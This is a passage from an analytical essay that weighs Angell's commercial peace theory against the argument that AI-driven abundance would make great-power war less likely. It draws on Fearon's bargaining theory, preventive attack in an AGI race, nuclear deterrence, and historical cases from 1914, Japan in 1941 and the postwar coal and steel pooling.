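On 1 July 1914, three days after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand at Sarajevo, General Sir Edmund Barrow attacked Angell's book in *The Fallacies of 'The Great Illusion'* (Barrow, 1914), questioning the theory that the projection of military power had become futile. Within five weeks the great powers were at war. The outbreak of war was not evidence for or against Angell's claim, which was about what a victor could gain, though it may have looked decisive. By 1920 the *Daily News* was calling him a prophet whose prophecies had come true, in a review that Angell reprinted at the front of *The Fruits of Victory*.

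The American admiral Alfred Mahan, the most influential naval writer of the period, had argued more fully that armed force has commercial value. He said Britain owed its commercial lead in the Napoleonic wars to the navy that had protected its trade. Angell replied that the navy had merely cancelled out Napoleon's force, and that Britain would have been richer with no navy at all if Napoleon had had no motive to attack. He could have answered Barrow the same way. The reply is good but limited, because it implies that a state facing an armed and deluded neighbour needs force, and therefore that its own weapons may alarm a neighbour who is not deluded.

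Mahan also thought that war came from the temper of the people, who ignore self-interest once roused. Angell answered, as Farrugia recounts, that he had never reduced politics to a single motive, and that changing one motive as important as this would change the character of international relations. Neither man could measure how large that change would be. Mahan further remarked, in a passage Angell also reprinted, that European states now armed less for conquest than to secure their share of the world's unexploited regions. The two disagreed less on this than it appears, because Angell had limited his case to civilised rivals in fully occupied territory and accepted that whoever first settled a newly discovered land had gained by it.

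The fairest criticism came after the war, from the Harvard economist Allyn Young, who discussed the book in his 1926 presidential address to the American Economic Association. Econlib reprints the passage. Young thought most economists agreed with Angell and had ignored the book because its conclusions seemed commonplace. But he believed Angell had overstated a good case. In Young's view, Angell gave too little weight to the special interests that a war or an imperial policy may serve, even when it does more harm to larger interests that are spread more thinly, and he did not properly distinguish immediate gains and losses from ultimate ones.

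Angell often asked whether an ordinary German would be richer if Germany owned Holland. That question doesn't answer Young's first point, because a shipbuilder or a colonial company can profit while ordinary taxpayers lose. Angell could have replied that taxpayers pay for the policy. He calculated that the naval race had cost Britain and Germany more in ten years than the indemnity France paid after its defeat in 1871, and he doubted that the German government could keep up the race if 65 million Germans understood its purpose. However, a shipbuilder with a fortune at stake has far more reason to lobby for the race than a taxpayer who loses a few marks a year has to organise against it.

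Angell's best reply on timing is the bank panic, which would hit the conqueror within days. His reply is weaker on annexations and indemnities, because a government can collect an indemnity this year while the loss of trade builds up over the next ten, when other ministers may be in office.

### Angell and Drexler, premise by premise

| | Angell | Drexler |
|---|---|---|
| Source of wealth | Specialised workers who exchange what they make, financed by credit | Automated production and research |
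| What fighting forfeits | The credit, suppliers and customers that a country already has | A share in a vast expansion, if conflict would cut the aggressor off from it |
| What a conqueror can seize | Almost nothing, because titles to property lose their value when he seizes them | Perhaps a great deal, though it adds little to the welfare of a state that is already very rich |
| What leaders must believe | That conquest no longer pays | That the expansion is coming, and that a fair share of it is enough |
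| When the wealth exists | Already in 1910 | In the future |

Angell argued that a conqueror is punished automatically. Nobody in London has to decide to retaliate, because frightened depositors damage the conqueror's economy without meaning to. This works only if the two economies are tied together, and automation could loosen those ties. An AI-rich world may still have banks, shared supply chains and foreign investors, and to that extent Angell's mechanism would still work, but Drexler does not base his argument on it.

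Angell and Drexler also differ on whether anything is left to seize. Angell described a bank in a western mining town that robbers kept attacking because it held gold for the miners' wages. When the mining company switched to paying by cheque, the bank no longer held the gold and the robbers stopped coming. In Drexler's version, the gold would still be in the bank, but the robbers would stay away because they expected to become so rich that it was not worth a gunfight. Angell's reasoning applies to any robber who wants gold and knows it has gone, but Drexler's applies only to robbers who expect the fortune to arrive and do not mind much if somebody else's is larger.

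Angell admitted that force might have been able to transfer wealth when wealth was corn or cattle. A data centre with its own power supply seems closer to cattle than to a share certificate, although it needs spare parts and skilled staff. If so, his claim that modern wealth is impossible to steal cannot support the AI argument.

Angell's concession about newly discovered land also applies to asteroids, which Hassabis expects AI to open to mining. Asteroids have no inhabitants who would keep the property, and no credit system would collapse if one state took the best ones first. Angell's reasoning therefore offers no grounds for restraint here. Drexler's does, provided that there is enough for everyone and that a scramble would put the rest of the expansion at risk.

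Both men make peace depend on persuasion, and Angell's campaign is the closest thing to a test of it. He had unusual help, including a foundation that the British industrialist Sir Richard Garton set up to spread his ideas. In a review of Ceadel's biography, *Living the Great Illusion*, Pedersen (2011) notes that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace spent about $36,000 (more than $800,000 today) on cheap foreign editions and sent 2,000 copies of the German translation to selected professors in 1913. War began the next year. One failure after so short a campaign does not prove that such persuasion is hopeless, particularly when so many readers misunderstood him, but it is discouraging for anyone who expects governments to absorb a stranger idea than Angell's in a few years.

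Angell understood part of the difficulty. When General von Bernhardi urged Germany to strike its enemies before they were ready, other countries naturally responded by arming. This seemed to prove Bernhardi right, which silenced the Germans who might have disagreed with him. A race to build powerful AI could discredit moderates in much the same way.

After the First World War, Angell wrote in *The Fruits of Victory* (1921) that the French government was pursuing policies it knew to be disastrous, because any French government that did not offer them to its people would fall. Drexler's plans are meant for decision-makers, and Angell's account suggests that convincing only them would not be enough.

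The most important difference is that Angell described wealth that people already had, while Drexler forecasts wealth that doesn't exist yet. Existing wealth has owners who will defend it. Mill relied on merchants with foreign customers, and Angell on financiers who would press their governments as soon as their balances were in danger. Apart from investors in AI companies, few people own anything that would lose its value if AI abundance failed to arrive, so there is no comparable lobby to protect that prospect.

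The AI argument has one clear advantage over Angell's, which is that it offers a larger inducement. Angell could promise a government only that it would keep what it had and save the cost of a war, while Drexler offers it many times more wealth than it has. That might persuade a leader who is unmoved by the prospect of avoiding losses.

Neither existing economic ties nor expected AI abundance is a secure foundation for peace. According to Farrugia's summary, one flaw Ceadel finds in Angell is that he assumed the economic conditions of Europe just before 1914 were permanent. Ties that had taken forty years to grow collapsed within weeks of the outbreak of war, and their deterrent effect ended. AI abundance that has not yet arrived cannot be disrupted in this way, but leaders may stop expecting it, and they would then lose their reason for restraint before any fighting began.

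## Why states fight although peace would leave both richer

Two governments may still fight even if Angell and Drexler are right that war would leave both sides worse off, and even if both governments know it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) explained how this can happen. He set aside leaders who misjudge the harm a war would do, and leaders who enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He thought both were important, but wanted to know whether governments with neither fault could still go to war.

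### A deal that beats fighting

Fearon's example is a quarrel over $100. Two people can keep the money if they agree on how to split it. Otherwise they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them, the $50 they can expect to win less the $20 cost. Any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

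The same reasoning applies to unequal opponents. Let the stake be worth 1, let p be A's chance of winning, and let a and b be what a war would cost A and B as shares of the stake. War is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both prefer a peaceful split that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. That range has width a + b, the combined cost of the war, so some deal is better for both as long as war costs something. If both sides dislike gambling, such deals exist even when fighting costs nothing.

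Some familiar explanations of war do not explain why states fight instead of settling. If a government attacked because it expected to gain more than it lost, that explains why it preferred war to leaving things as they were, but not why it preferred war to a settlement that gave it the same gains without the losses. The lack of a world government also explains little by itself, because it leaves states free to settle as well as to fight.

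The costs in the formula are relative to the stake, so growth can raise or lower them. Suppose the $100 becomes $1,000. If a fight still costs each side $20, the acceptable splits run only from $480 to $520, a range covering 4% of the money, down from 40%. If the cost grows in proportion to the stake, to $200 each, the range still covers 40%.

Erik Gartzke, who proposed the capitalist peace theory, gives the example of two passers-by who are unlikely to fight over a quarter they both see on the pavement but might fight over a sack of $100 bills. Wealth can make some stakes trivial and others worth fighting for. In a very rich world, the South China Sea might be too trivial to fight over, as Drexler suggested, but states might still fight for control of the technology that produces the riches.

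High stakes narrow the range of deals that both states prefer to war, which leaves less room for error when something else gets in the way of a settlement. They do not cause war on their own, because even a narrow range contains some deals.

### When both sides expect to win

If both people in the quarrel over $100 are certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split can give both of them that much. Milder optimism also rules out a deal if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140%, for example 71% each. If the stake is $1,000 and fighting still costs each person $20, the limit drops to 104%, so estimates of 53% each would rule out a deal.

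Two governments could clear up such a disagreement by telling each other what they know. Fearon argues that they often cannot, because a government can get better terms by exaggerating its strength or determination, and its rival knows this. In 1903, the year before it went to war with Russia, Japan repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria. The Tsar and his advisers made no real concessions because they believed Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese knew how much their army had improved, and their intelligence service had clearly identified Russia's weaknesses in the region. But the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

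Fearon suspected that secrets about military strength matter less often than this case suggests. He knew of no clear instance in which leaders took a rival's stubbornness in a crisis as a sign that its forces were stronger than they had thought. But leaders very often revise their view of a rival's willingness to fight. A state can show that willingness by doing something that hurts its own interests, such as making a threat that alarms its investors.

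AI may make it harder for states to judge each other's military strength. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's theory to a war between people and AI systems, and argues that the two sides could easily disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war. Two states that depend on AI for their defence would have some of the same trouble. Neither could demonstrate a new cyberweapon without helping the other block it.

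Sarah Kreps discusses this kind of uncertainty in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by the RAND Corporation and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. She thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI in which rivals cannot tell how much progress the others have made. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer.

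Almost every dispute involves uncertainty, however, and few end in war. Gartzke made this objection to Fearon in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999). He argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If he is right, bargaining theory can help identify what would make war more likely in an AI-rich world, but it cannot predict how any one crisis will end.

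### Stakes that are hard to divide

In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. A throne cannot be divided, and when a stake allows only two outcomes, there may be none that both sides will accept.

Fearon accepts in principle that states may fight because they can't divide what they are fighting over, but he finds this less convincing than the other explanations. States can usually add money or concessions on other matters to make a deal divisible. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. States could also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. Nobody seems to have proposed that the two candidates for the Spanish throne alternate every three years, but Fearon attributes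 this to domestic politics and convention rather than to the throne being indivisible.

Growth ought to help with such disputes, since rich states have more to offer in exchange for whatever they cannot divide. Only one country can be the first to build AGI, for instance, but it could share the income with others. It would still be difficult to get states to keep to the deal. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a lottery over an indivisible prize fails if the loser would rather fight than accept the result.

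### When a rival cannot bind its future self

Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. States are in the same position when whoever strikes first has a large advantage. Fearon doubts that this advantage has often been large enough to cause a war by itself.

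He considers preventive attacks more important. A state whose power is declining may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. It may do so even if it doesn't expect its rival to invade later, because it fears the terms it will have to accept once the rival is stronger. The rival would like to promise better terms, but will have no reason to keep the promise once it has the advantage.

An example with invented numbers shows how abundance can make this problem worse. A and B dispute one prize now and another later. Both know all the figures and care only about how much they can expect to get on average. A would have a 50% chance of winning a war today but only a 20% chance later. A war today would settle who gets both prizes, and any war destroys 20% of what they are fighting over.

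Suppose first that each prize is worth 1. A expects 0.8 from war today, half of the 1.6 that the war would leave. B can offer A all of today's prize. When the second prize comes up, A can still threaten a war worth 0.16 to it, so B will have to give it at least that much. With that offer, A can count on 1.16 from peace, which is more than it expects from war, so B can secure peace by offering less.

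Now suppose the second prize is worth 1,000. A and B each expect about 400 from war today. Both would do better if B paid A 450 to keep the peace, which would leave B with 551. But A has no reason to believe such an offer. When the second prize arrives, B will expect 640 from fighting over it, and will break any promise that leaves it with less. Peace would therefore give A at most 360 from the second prize, plus the 1 that B can hand over today. That is less than A expects from war, so A fights.

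| Prizes now and later | Share that war destroys | A's expected gain from war today | Most that B can credibly promise A | What A gets if B later drives the hardest bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 20% | 0.8 | 1.36 | 1.16 |
| 1 and 1,000 | 20% | 400 | 361 | 161 |
| 1 and 1,000 | 40% | 300 | 521 | 121 |

If war destroys 40%, peace becomes possible again but not certain. B would also lose more by fighting later, so it can credibly promise A up to 521. In Fearon's model, the rising state takes everything its new strength allows, which would leave A with only 121, and A would fight. If the two sides instead split equally what they saved by not fighting over the second prize, A would get 321 and keep the peace.

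B has little to offer A today. If war destroys 20%, no promise B can credibly make is enough to prevent it once the second prize is more than 15 times as large as the first. That limit falls to 2.5 times if A expects B to drive the hardest bargain.

Diminishing returns make peace easier to reach, but less than one might hope. Suppose A and B have logarithmic utility, as Drexler assumes, and the loser of a war ends up with 0.5. With prizes of 1 and 1,000 and 20% destruction, A would accept a certain 20 units instead of fighting today. B would fear a later war as much as A does, so it could credibly promise A more than 800. But A's fear of war would also weaken its bargaining position later. If B bargained ruthlessly, it could leave A with fewer than 10 units, so A would still have reason to fight now.

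Powell traced many bargaining failures to large and rapid shifts in power. These failures occur when the declining side would lose more from the shift than peace would save. In the second case, A's expected gain from fighting over the large prize falls by 240, from 400 to 160, while peace saves only 200. If war destroyed 40% of the prize instead of 20%, A's expected gain would fall by 180, less than the 400 that peace would save.

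Fearon reached a similar result for two states that bargain again and again without end. Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning now and p₂ its chance from the next period on. Let δ be the value of next period's gains relative to this period's, and c the cost of war to the declining state, with one period's stake worth 1. The declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Suppose the rising state's chance of winning goes from 50% to 80%, and a war would cost the declining state a full period's stake. If the declining state values the next period half as much as this one, the left side of the inequality is −0.1 and the right side is 0.25, so it does not attack. If it values the next period 90% as much, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.01, so it attacks.

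Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argue that states can have more reason to fight when the future matters more to them, even if power would not shift by itself. This contradicts the common intuition, which Drexler shares, that states with a great deal to look forward to will behave more carefully. They argue that a side that does better than its opponent today will also do better tomorrow, so the rewards of victory compound. A settlement divides today's wealth, but each side has to give up the chance of a permanent advantage. Skaperdas (2006) contrasts this advantage with "armed peace", which tends to preserve the status quo. The advantage is worth more when the future matters more, and McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, found the predicted increase in conflict in a laboratory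 experiment.

A rising state can sometimes make itself less frightening by giving up or limiting part of its new strength. Fearon notes that it may have reason to do so, as European powers did when they let rivals make compensating gains. If B could guarantee that A's chance of winning would fall only to 25%, it could credibly promise 401, which is just enough for peace. An AI leader might have to share chips or models before they had made much money. The transfer would have to be irrevocable, because a rival would have little faith in access that the leader could later switch off.

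### Preventive attack in a race to AGI

AGI could bring the large future prize and the shift in power at the same time. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect AI to reshape the balance of power among nations. A government that believed this and expected to come second would be in A's position.

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller regards preventive attack as the path to war most relevant to an AGI race. A government might attack because a rival seemed about to win and become far more powerful, or it might attack after winning to preserve its own lead. An attacker could bomb or quietly sabotage data centres, chip factories and power stations. It could also target the AI models themselves and the researchers who build them.

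Greater openness would help only partly. Kreps is probably right that it would reduce miscalculation, but in the illustration A attacks even though A and B have no secrets from each other. A government that saw a rival's progress clearly could even conclude that it had little time left to act.

Mueller puts more weight on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. A lead with little military value could still provoke an attack if the other side thought it decisive. He therefore advises whoever is ahead not to oversell AGI's power to transform war and coercion, though he notes that the US government has little influence over how AGI is portrayed compared with companies and individuals who want to attract investment.

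This advice is hard to combine with Drexler's, which requires leaders to believe in enormous growth before it happens. Mueller writes that AGI's advocates say it could bring irresistible weapons, invulnerable defences, and explosive growth that shifts the distribution of power in one state's favour. A minister who expects such growth may well conclude that coming second is intolerable, so the forecast would have to include a believable account of how the second-placed country would get its share.

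A state can try to prevent an attack by protecting its AI industry, by threatening to retaliate, or by making peace more attractive to its rival. Mueller argues that the appeal of peace matters because governments compare war with the alternative they expect, and desperate ones have started disastrous wars, as Japan did in 1941. Sharing the benefits of AGI could make peace more attractive. But a state can cut them off later, so Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue for as long as the recipient behaves well and when neither side would gain much by breaking the agreement. Sharing technology is also risky, since it may strengthen a rival while calming it.

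He also warns against assuming that China's leaders want to stop American progress. They might let American firms develop the technology first, learn from them through espionage, and expect to use it better. Leaders who thought this way would not expect power to shift against them for long, and would have little reason to attack.

### Why nuclear weapons change the calculation

In the illustration, B can expect 640 from a later war because it can seize the prize by force. Fearon himself argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that an AGI-rich state could not do this to a country with well-protected nuclear weapons.

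Before 1945, a state's ability to resist invasion depended on the size of its forces and its allies, and so ultimately on its population and economy. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but it is quite secure against invasion because its nuclear weapons could destroy an attacker's cities without its first having to defeat the attacker's army. Fearon argues that, by the same reasoning, AGI could make a country vastly richer without giving it much more power to take territory from a nuclear-armed rival.

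To escape this limit, the richer state would need either a first strike that destroyed all the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The defender could add decoys and disconnect its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a state from smuggling small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, but does not expect such AI.

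He compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength usually decide the result. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The richer side can lose if it cares less about what is at stake. War remains possible, and it becomes more likely when both sides care a lot, as they might over Taiwan.

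If Fearon is right, the country that falls behind in AI loses much less bargaining power than wealth, and a war would destroy far more than 20% of the prize. Both changes make peace easier, but neither depends on rich states having less to fight over. Nuclear weapons also discourage conquest, so if the nuclear powers avoid war with one another in an AI-rich world, it will be hard to tell how much abundance contributed. Countries without nuclear weapons would be a better test. Fearon accepts that AGI could help its owner take territory from them, so if rich states left even undefended neighbours alone, that would be stronger evidence that abundance promotes peace.

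Fearon acknowledges that if AGI made it somewhat easier to destroy a rival's nuclear forces, the rival would build new ones or hide them differently, and the resulting arms race could be dangerous as well as expensive. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely. He is more concerned that in an intense crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike.

Nuclear weapons also protect data centres less reliably than they protect capitals. Mueller is certain that some attacks would be too small or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, though neither side could be sure where that threshold lay. The threat of retaliation also does little to deter a saboteur who expects to remain anonymous.

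He is still fairly optimistic about the larger danger. In a July 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he, Zachary Burdette and two other colleagues reviewed six ways AI might cause the next big war and concluded that it probably would not. In his chapter he points out that states have always had reasons to hate one another, yet wars between them have been rare, especially in the past 80 years. Leaders tend to avoid risks they recognise as large, and the harm a great-power war would do is plain to see. He sees no reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes about AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous. Small covert attacks are harder to deter, and he wants governments to take them seriously because a small war can turn into a big one.

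## Trading partners in 1914, in the 1930s and in Europe after 1945

In August 1914 Germany went to war with Russia, France and Britain, which together accounted for nearly a third of its foreign trade. Critics of commercial peace theory have cited the case ever since. They can also point to Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 after years of relying on American oil. Defenders point to France and West Germany, which began to pool their coal and steel industries in 1952 and have remained at peace. In all three cases, governments' expectations of trade mattered at least as much as its volume.

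### What the belligerents stood to lose in 1914

Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, give the share of each power's foreign trade that it did with each of the others in 1913:

| Pair | In the war of 1914 | Share of the first country's trade | Share of the second country's trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia | Enemies | 14% | 45% |
| Britain and Germany | Enemies | 10% | 12% |
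| France and Germany | Enemies | 12% | 7% |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia | Enemies | 4% | 3% |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | Allies | 9% | 37% |
| Britain and France | Allies | 7% | 14% |
| Britain and Russia | Allies | 5% | 19% |
| France and Russia | Allies | 4% | 8% |

Russia traded far more with Germany than with its two main allies combined. Germany's foreign trade equaled about 38% of its national product, and its trade with its three main enemies equaled roughly an eighth. German firms also financed iron mines in the French district of Longwy-Briey, and French banks made short-term loans in Berlin.

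Austria-Hungary and Russia, which had been quarrelling over the Balkans for decades, traded much less. The data contain no 1913 figure for trade between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, but that trade had shrunk since 1906, when Austria-Hungary stopped buying Serbian livestock and Serbia found customers elsewhere.

### What the bond market expected

Governments at war often print money or default, so investors who expect a war sell the bonds of the countries likely to fight. Prices then fall, which raises yields, the annual returns to buyers. In *Earning from History?*, Ferguson (2008) used weekly yields in London to work out when investors began to expect the First World War.

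German bonds yielded 3.90% on 5 June 1914, three weeks before the assassination at Sarajevo, and 3.95% on 24 July, the day after Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia. Russian bonds yielded 4.13% on both dates. Only Austrian yields had moved much, from 4.65% on 10 July to 5.00% two weeks later. Then the market collapsed, and the German yield reached 4.11% on 31 July. The price of a German bond paying 3 a year had fallen from about 77 to 73 since early June. By 31 July every major stock exchange in Europe had closed, and London's stayed shut until January.

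In an earlier article, *Political risk and the international bond market* (2006), Ferguson found that political events moved London bond prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. He concludes that the First World War surprised some of the best-informed people in the world, and that histories that make it look highly probable must be badly wrong.

The surprise seems real, but his conclusion about the histories is too strong. Investors were not in the cabinets that made the decisions. Money was also plentiful before 1914, as Ferguson points out, and this may have kept yields low whatever the politics. The economist Hélène Rey, commenting on the 2008 paper, suggested that markets may not price a catastrophe that nobody can insure against.

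The timing of investors' alarm in 1914 is a problem for Angell, who had counted on frightened financiers to restrain their governments. Something like this did happen in 1911, when France and Germany clashed over Morocco. French lenders withdrew their short-term loans from Berlin, share prices fell heavily, and German financiers asked for an easing of tension. The historian L.C.F. Turner, whom Gartzke and Lupu quote, lists this financial pressure among three reasons why Germany backed down. In 1914 investors took fright only in the last week of July, when Austria-Hungary had already sent its ultimatum and armies were preparing to mobilise, so financial pressure could do little to restrain governments that had already committed themselves.

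### Did interdependence fail?

Most political scientists have regarded the outbreak of war in 1914 as evidence that trade does little to prevent war, because the countries that fought had traded so much with each other.

The outbreak of war in 1914 is only modest evidence that trade does nothing to prevent war. Suppose that trade halves the chance of a general European war, from 2% a year to 1%. The chance of at least one such war in the 43 years from 1871 to 1914 is then 35%, compared with 58% if trade does nothing. Someone who began by thinking these two views equally likely, and then learned only that a war had come by 1914, should raise the chance that trade does nothing from 50% to 62%.

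Gartzke and Lupu argue that interdependence restrained the states that had it. Britain and France came close to war over Siam in 1893 and over the upper Nile in 1898. France and Germany had two crises over Morocco, and in 1904 the Russian navy fired on British fishing boats that it had mistaken for Japanese warships. All these disputes ended without war. In the Balkans and around the Ottoman Empire, where states traded little with one another, wars broke out in 1876, 1877, 1885, 1897, 1912 and 1913. The war of 1914 also began there, between Austria-Hungary and Serbia.

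Gartzke and Lupu blame the alliances for the conflict's spread. Germany and Russia each knew that the other had reasons to avoid a war between them, so neither could easily make a convincing threat. One solution was for Germany to tie itself more tightly to Austria-Hungary, and Russia to Serbia, because these partners had less trade to lose and were readier to fight. This made the threats more credible, but it also gave the partners much of the decision about whether to go to war.

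Political scientists call such a contest a game of Chicken, after the dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose each side gains 1 by winning a crisis, loses 1 by backing down alone, loses nothing if both back down, and loses 10 in a war. Each side then does better by standing firm if the chance that the other will also stand firm is below 10%. If the loss from war is only 4, the limit is 25%. A more damaging war therefore makes a bluff riskier, as commercial peace theory predicts. But Russia had given way over Bosnia in 1909, and both Germany and Russia had held back during the Balkan Wars. If these precedents made each 95% certain that the other would back down in 1914, both would stand firm and war would follow, even with a loss of 10.

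In this game, a government that knows war would be ruinous can be encouraged to take risks because it expects its rival to avoid war. German leaders may have made the same mistake about Britain, since some of them expected it to stay neutral, partly to protect its trade. The same could happen in a world made rich by AI if each power believed that the other had too much to lose.

The comparison between west and east has weaknesses. The western crises were mostly about colonies, and a government could give up a claim in Morocco more easily than Austria-Hungary could ignore a neighbour whose nationalism threatened to break up the empire. Germany and Russia, the pair with the most trade in the table, also made the decisions that turned a Balkan war into a European one. Gartzke and Lupu acknowledge that they have not traced the peaceful outcomes to ministers' fears for trade. They add, fairly,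 that such evidence may be scarce, since a leader who avoids a quarrel for the sake of business may leave no record of doing so. Their study shows that 1914 is weak evidence against the commercial peace, but it does not establish that trade kept the western crises from becoming wars.

Patrick McDonald and Kevin Sweeney focus on tariffs. In a 2007 study covering 1865 to 1914, they found that countries with lower barriers to trade got into fewer military disputes. The amount of trade can be misleading, because steamships and railways made trade grow even while governments were trying to restrict it. Tariffs are a better guide to who has influence at home. Exporters who can compete without protection want good relations with their customers, while producers who depend on it have less to fear from a quarrel. On this reading, protection had already weakened the commercial peace by 1914, and rising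 tariffs between Germany and Russia were a warning sign. Gartzke and Lupu build on the study but prefer to measure trade itself, because they suspect that protection is too closely tied to the forces that push states towards war. If so, high tariffs may be more a symptom of hostility than a cause.

### Trade as a weapon

The historian Nicholas Lambert argues in *Planning Armageddon* (2012) that Britain intended to use the world economy against Germany. Epstein, Brobst and colleagues (2014) describe the reasoning in *Roundtable Review, Volume XV, No. 18*. British firms dominated international banking, communications and merchant shipping, so Britain might bring down the German economy within months by denying Germany these services at the outbreak of war while keeping them for itself. The financial panic of 1907 had shown how quickly such a shock could spread. According to Lambert, ministers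 adopted the plan in 1912 and authorised the Admiralty to start parts of it as soon as war came.

The campaign began in August 1914 and lost political support within weeks. British bankers and shipowners wanted to keep their profits. Neutral countries protested, above all the United States, where congressional elections were three months away and cotton growers had borrowed against a crop they could no longer ship to Europe. Britain soon fell back on a more traditional blockade.

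Lambert's critics say his evidence and methods cannot support the claim that Britain believed in 1912 that it had a plan for a quick and bloodless victory. *The Fourth Fighting Service* (2024), a study of early British sanctions based partly on government archives, makes the more cautious claim that pre-war thinking about using interdependence as a weapon was serious but unguided.

Even the cautious version complicates commercial peace theory. Angell believed that a conqueror would accidentally damage his own economy. Some British officials saw that Britain could use the same ties to damage an enemy deliberately, and that the enemy would suffer most of the harm. Interdependence may make war less frightening to a state that controls the banks and ships, while giving the state that depends on them a reason to escape that dependence. But the cotton crisis shows a limit to such power, since Britain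 could not easily cut off Germany without also hurting neutral countries whose goodwill it needed.

### Japan and the fear of losing trade

The political scientist Dale Copeland has built a general theory around this fear. In *Economic Interdependence and War*, Copeland (2014) argues that leaders look less at their current trade than at the trade they expect in future. As Snyder (2015) explains in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, Copeland is trying to reconcile two older theories, the liberal one behind the commercial peace and the realist one, which holds that interdependence makes states vulnerable and tempts them to seize what they need. Copeland thinks both can be right, depending on what trade a state expects.

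An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Trade with a supplier is worth 10 to a state if it continues and −20 if the supplier cuts it off, because the state has built its factories and navy around those imports. A war to seize other supplies is worth −5 on balance. If the state thinks trade is 90% likely to continue, peace is worth 7 (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20). If it puts the chance at 30%, peace is worth −11, and war looks less bad. Peace and war are worth the same when the chance is 50%.

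A state with only a fifth of this dependence gains 2 from trade and would lose 4 from a cut-off. It prefers peace even if it is certain that trade will end, because −4 is better than the −5 it expects from war. Dependence therefore strengthens peace when leaders are optimistic about trade and weakens it when they are pessimistic.

Japan in 1941 is the best-known case of pessimism about future trade. It bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States and had been fighting in China since 1937. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina. The American government froze Japan's assets, which soon stopped the oil, and Britain and the Dutch government in exile also imposed restrictions. Japan had enough oil in reserve for perhaps two years, and less if its fleet went into action. Washington wanted Japan to leave China before normal trade resumed. Each month of negotiation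 left the navy with less fuel, so leaders who thought the talks would fail had a reason to fight soon. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and moved to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

By then Japan had little trade with the United States left to lose by going to war. The embargo may have been a justified response to Japanese aggression, but it removed a reason for restraint and gave Japan a motive to attack.

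Japan's pessimism does not explain the war by itself. Its conquests had provoked the embargo, and it could have recovered the oil by giving them up. Its leaders preferred to risk a war with a much larger economy. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Copeland's book, Benjamin Fordham notes that many of these leaders expected to lose but went ahead because they cared so much about Japan's standing as a great power. Assassinations had helped to remove more cautious politicians. Copeland says that domestic politics hardly ever matters in decisions about war and peace, and Fordham replies that it can determine who makes those decisions.

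Copeland tests his theory on 40 periods of great-power conflict between 1790 and 1991, and reports a success rate of 86.7%. That figure deserves some caution because, as Fordham points out, Copeland chose periods that ended in a crisis or a war, leaving out long stretches of peace such as relations between Britain and the United States after 1896. If trade helped keep the peace in those years, his method would miss it. The figure also depends on how Copeland divides history, since he counts the Cold War as eleven cases and the Napoleonic Wars as one.

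Fordham also doubts that the theory differs from liberalism as much as Copeland says, because a state's opportunity cost of war was always the trade it would have had in future, and scholars used current trade only as a convenient measure of it. This seems right, and it makes the theory less novel. The theory is still useful, though, because current trade can be a poor guide to a state's prospects, as it was for Japan in early 1941.

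In Europe, investors saw the Second World War coming far more clearly than the First. Ferguson shows that German bonds fell in London almost from the day Hitler took office in 1933, and that French bonds began to slide in 1935. This foresight did not prevent the war, but it did influence people in London, where several merchant banks held German bills that were partly in default. A war would have forced the banks to write the bills off, which gave them a reason to support concessions to Hitler. Germany owed the money, so it had no such reason to avoid war. Financial ties can therefore restrain the side that already wants peace, and may make its opponent bolder.

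### Coal and steel after 1945

On 9 May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority. Jean Monnet, who ran France's economic planning, had led the drafting of the proposal. Schuman said that it would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined them, and the European Coal and Steel Community began work in 1952.

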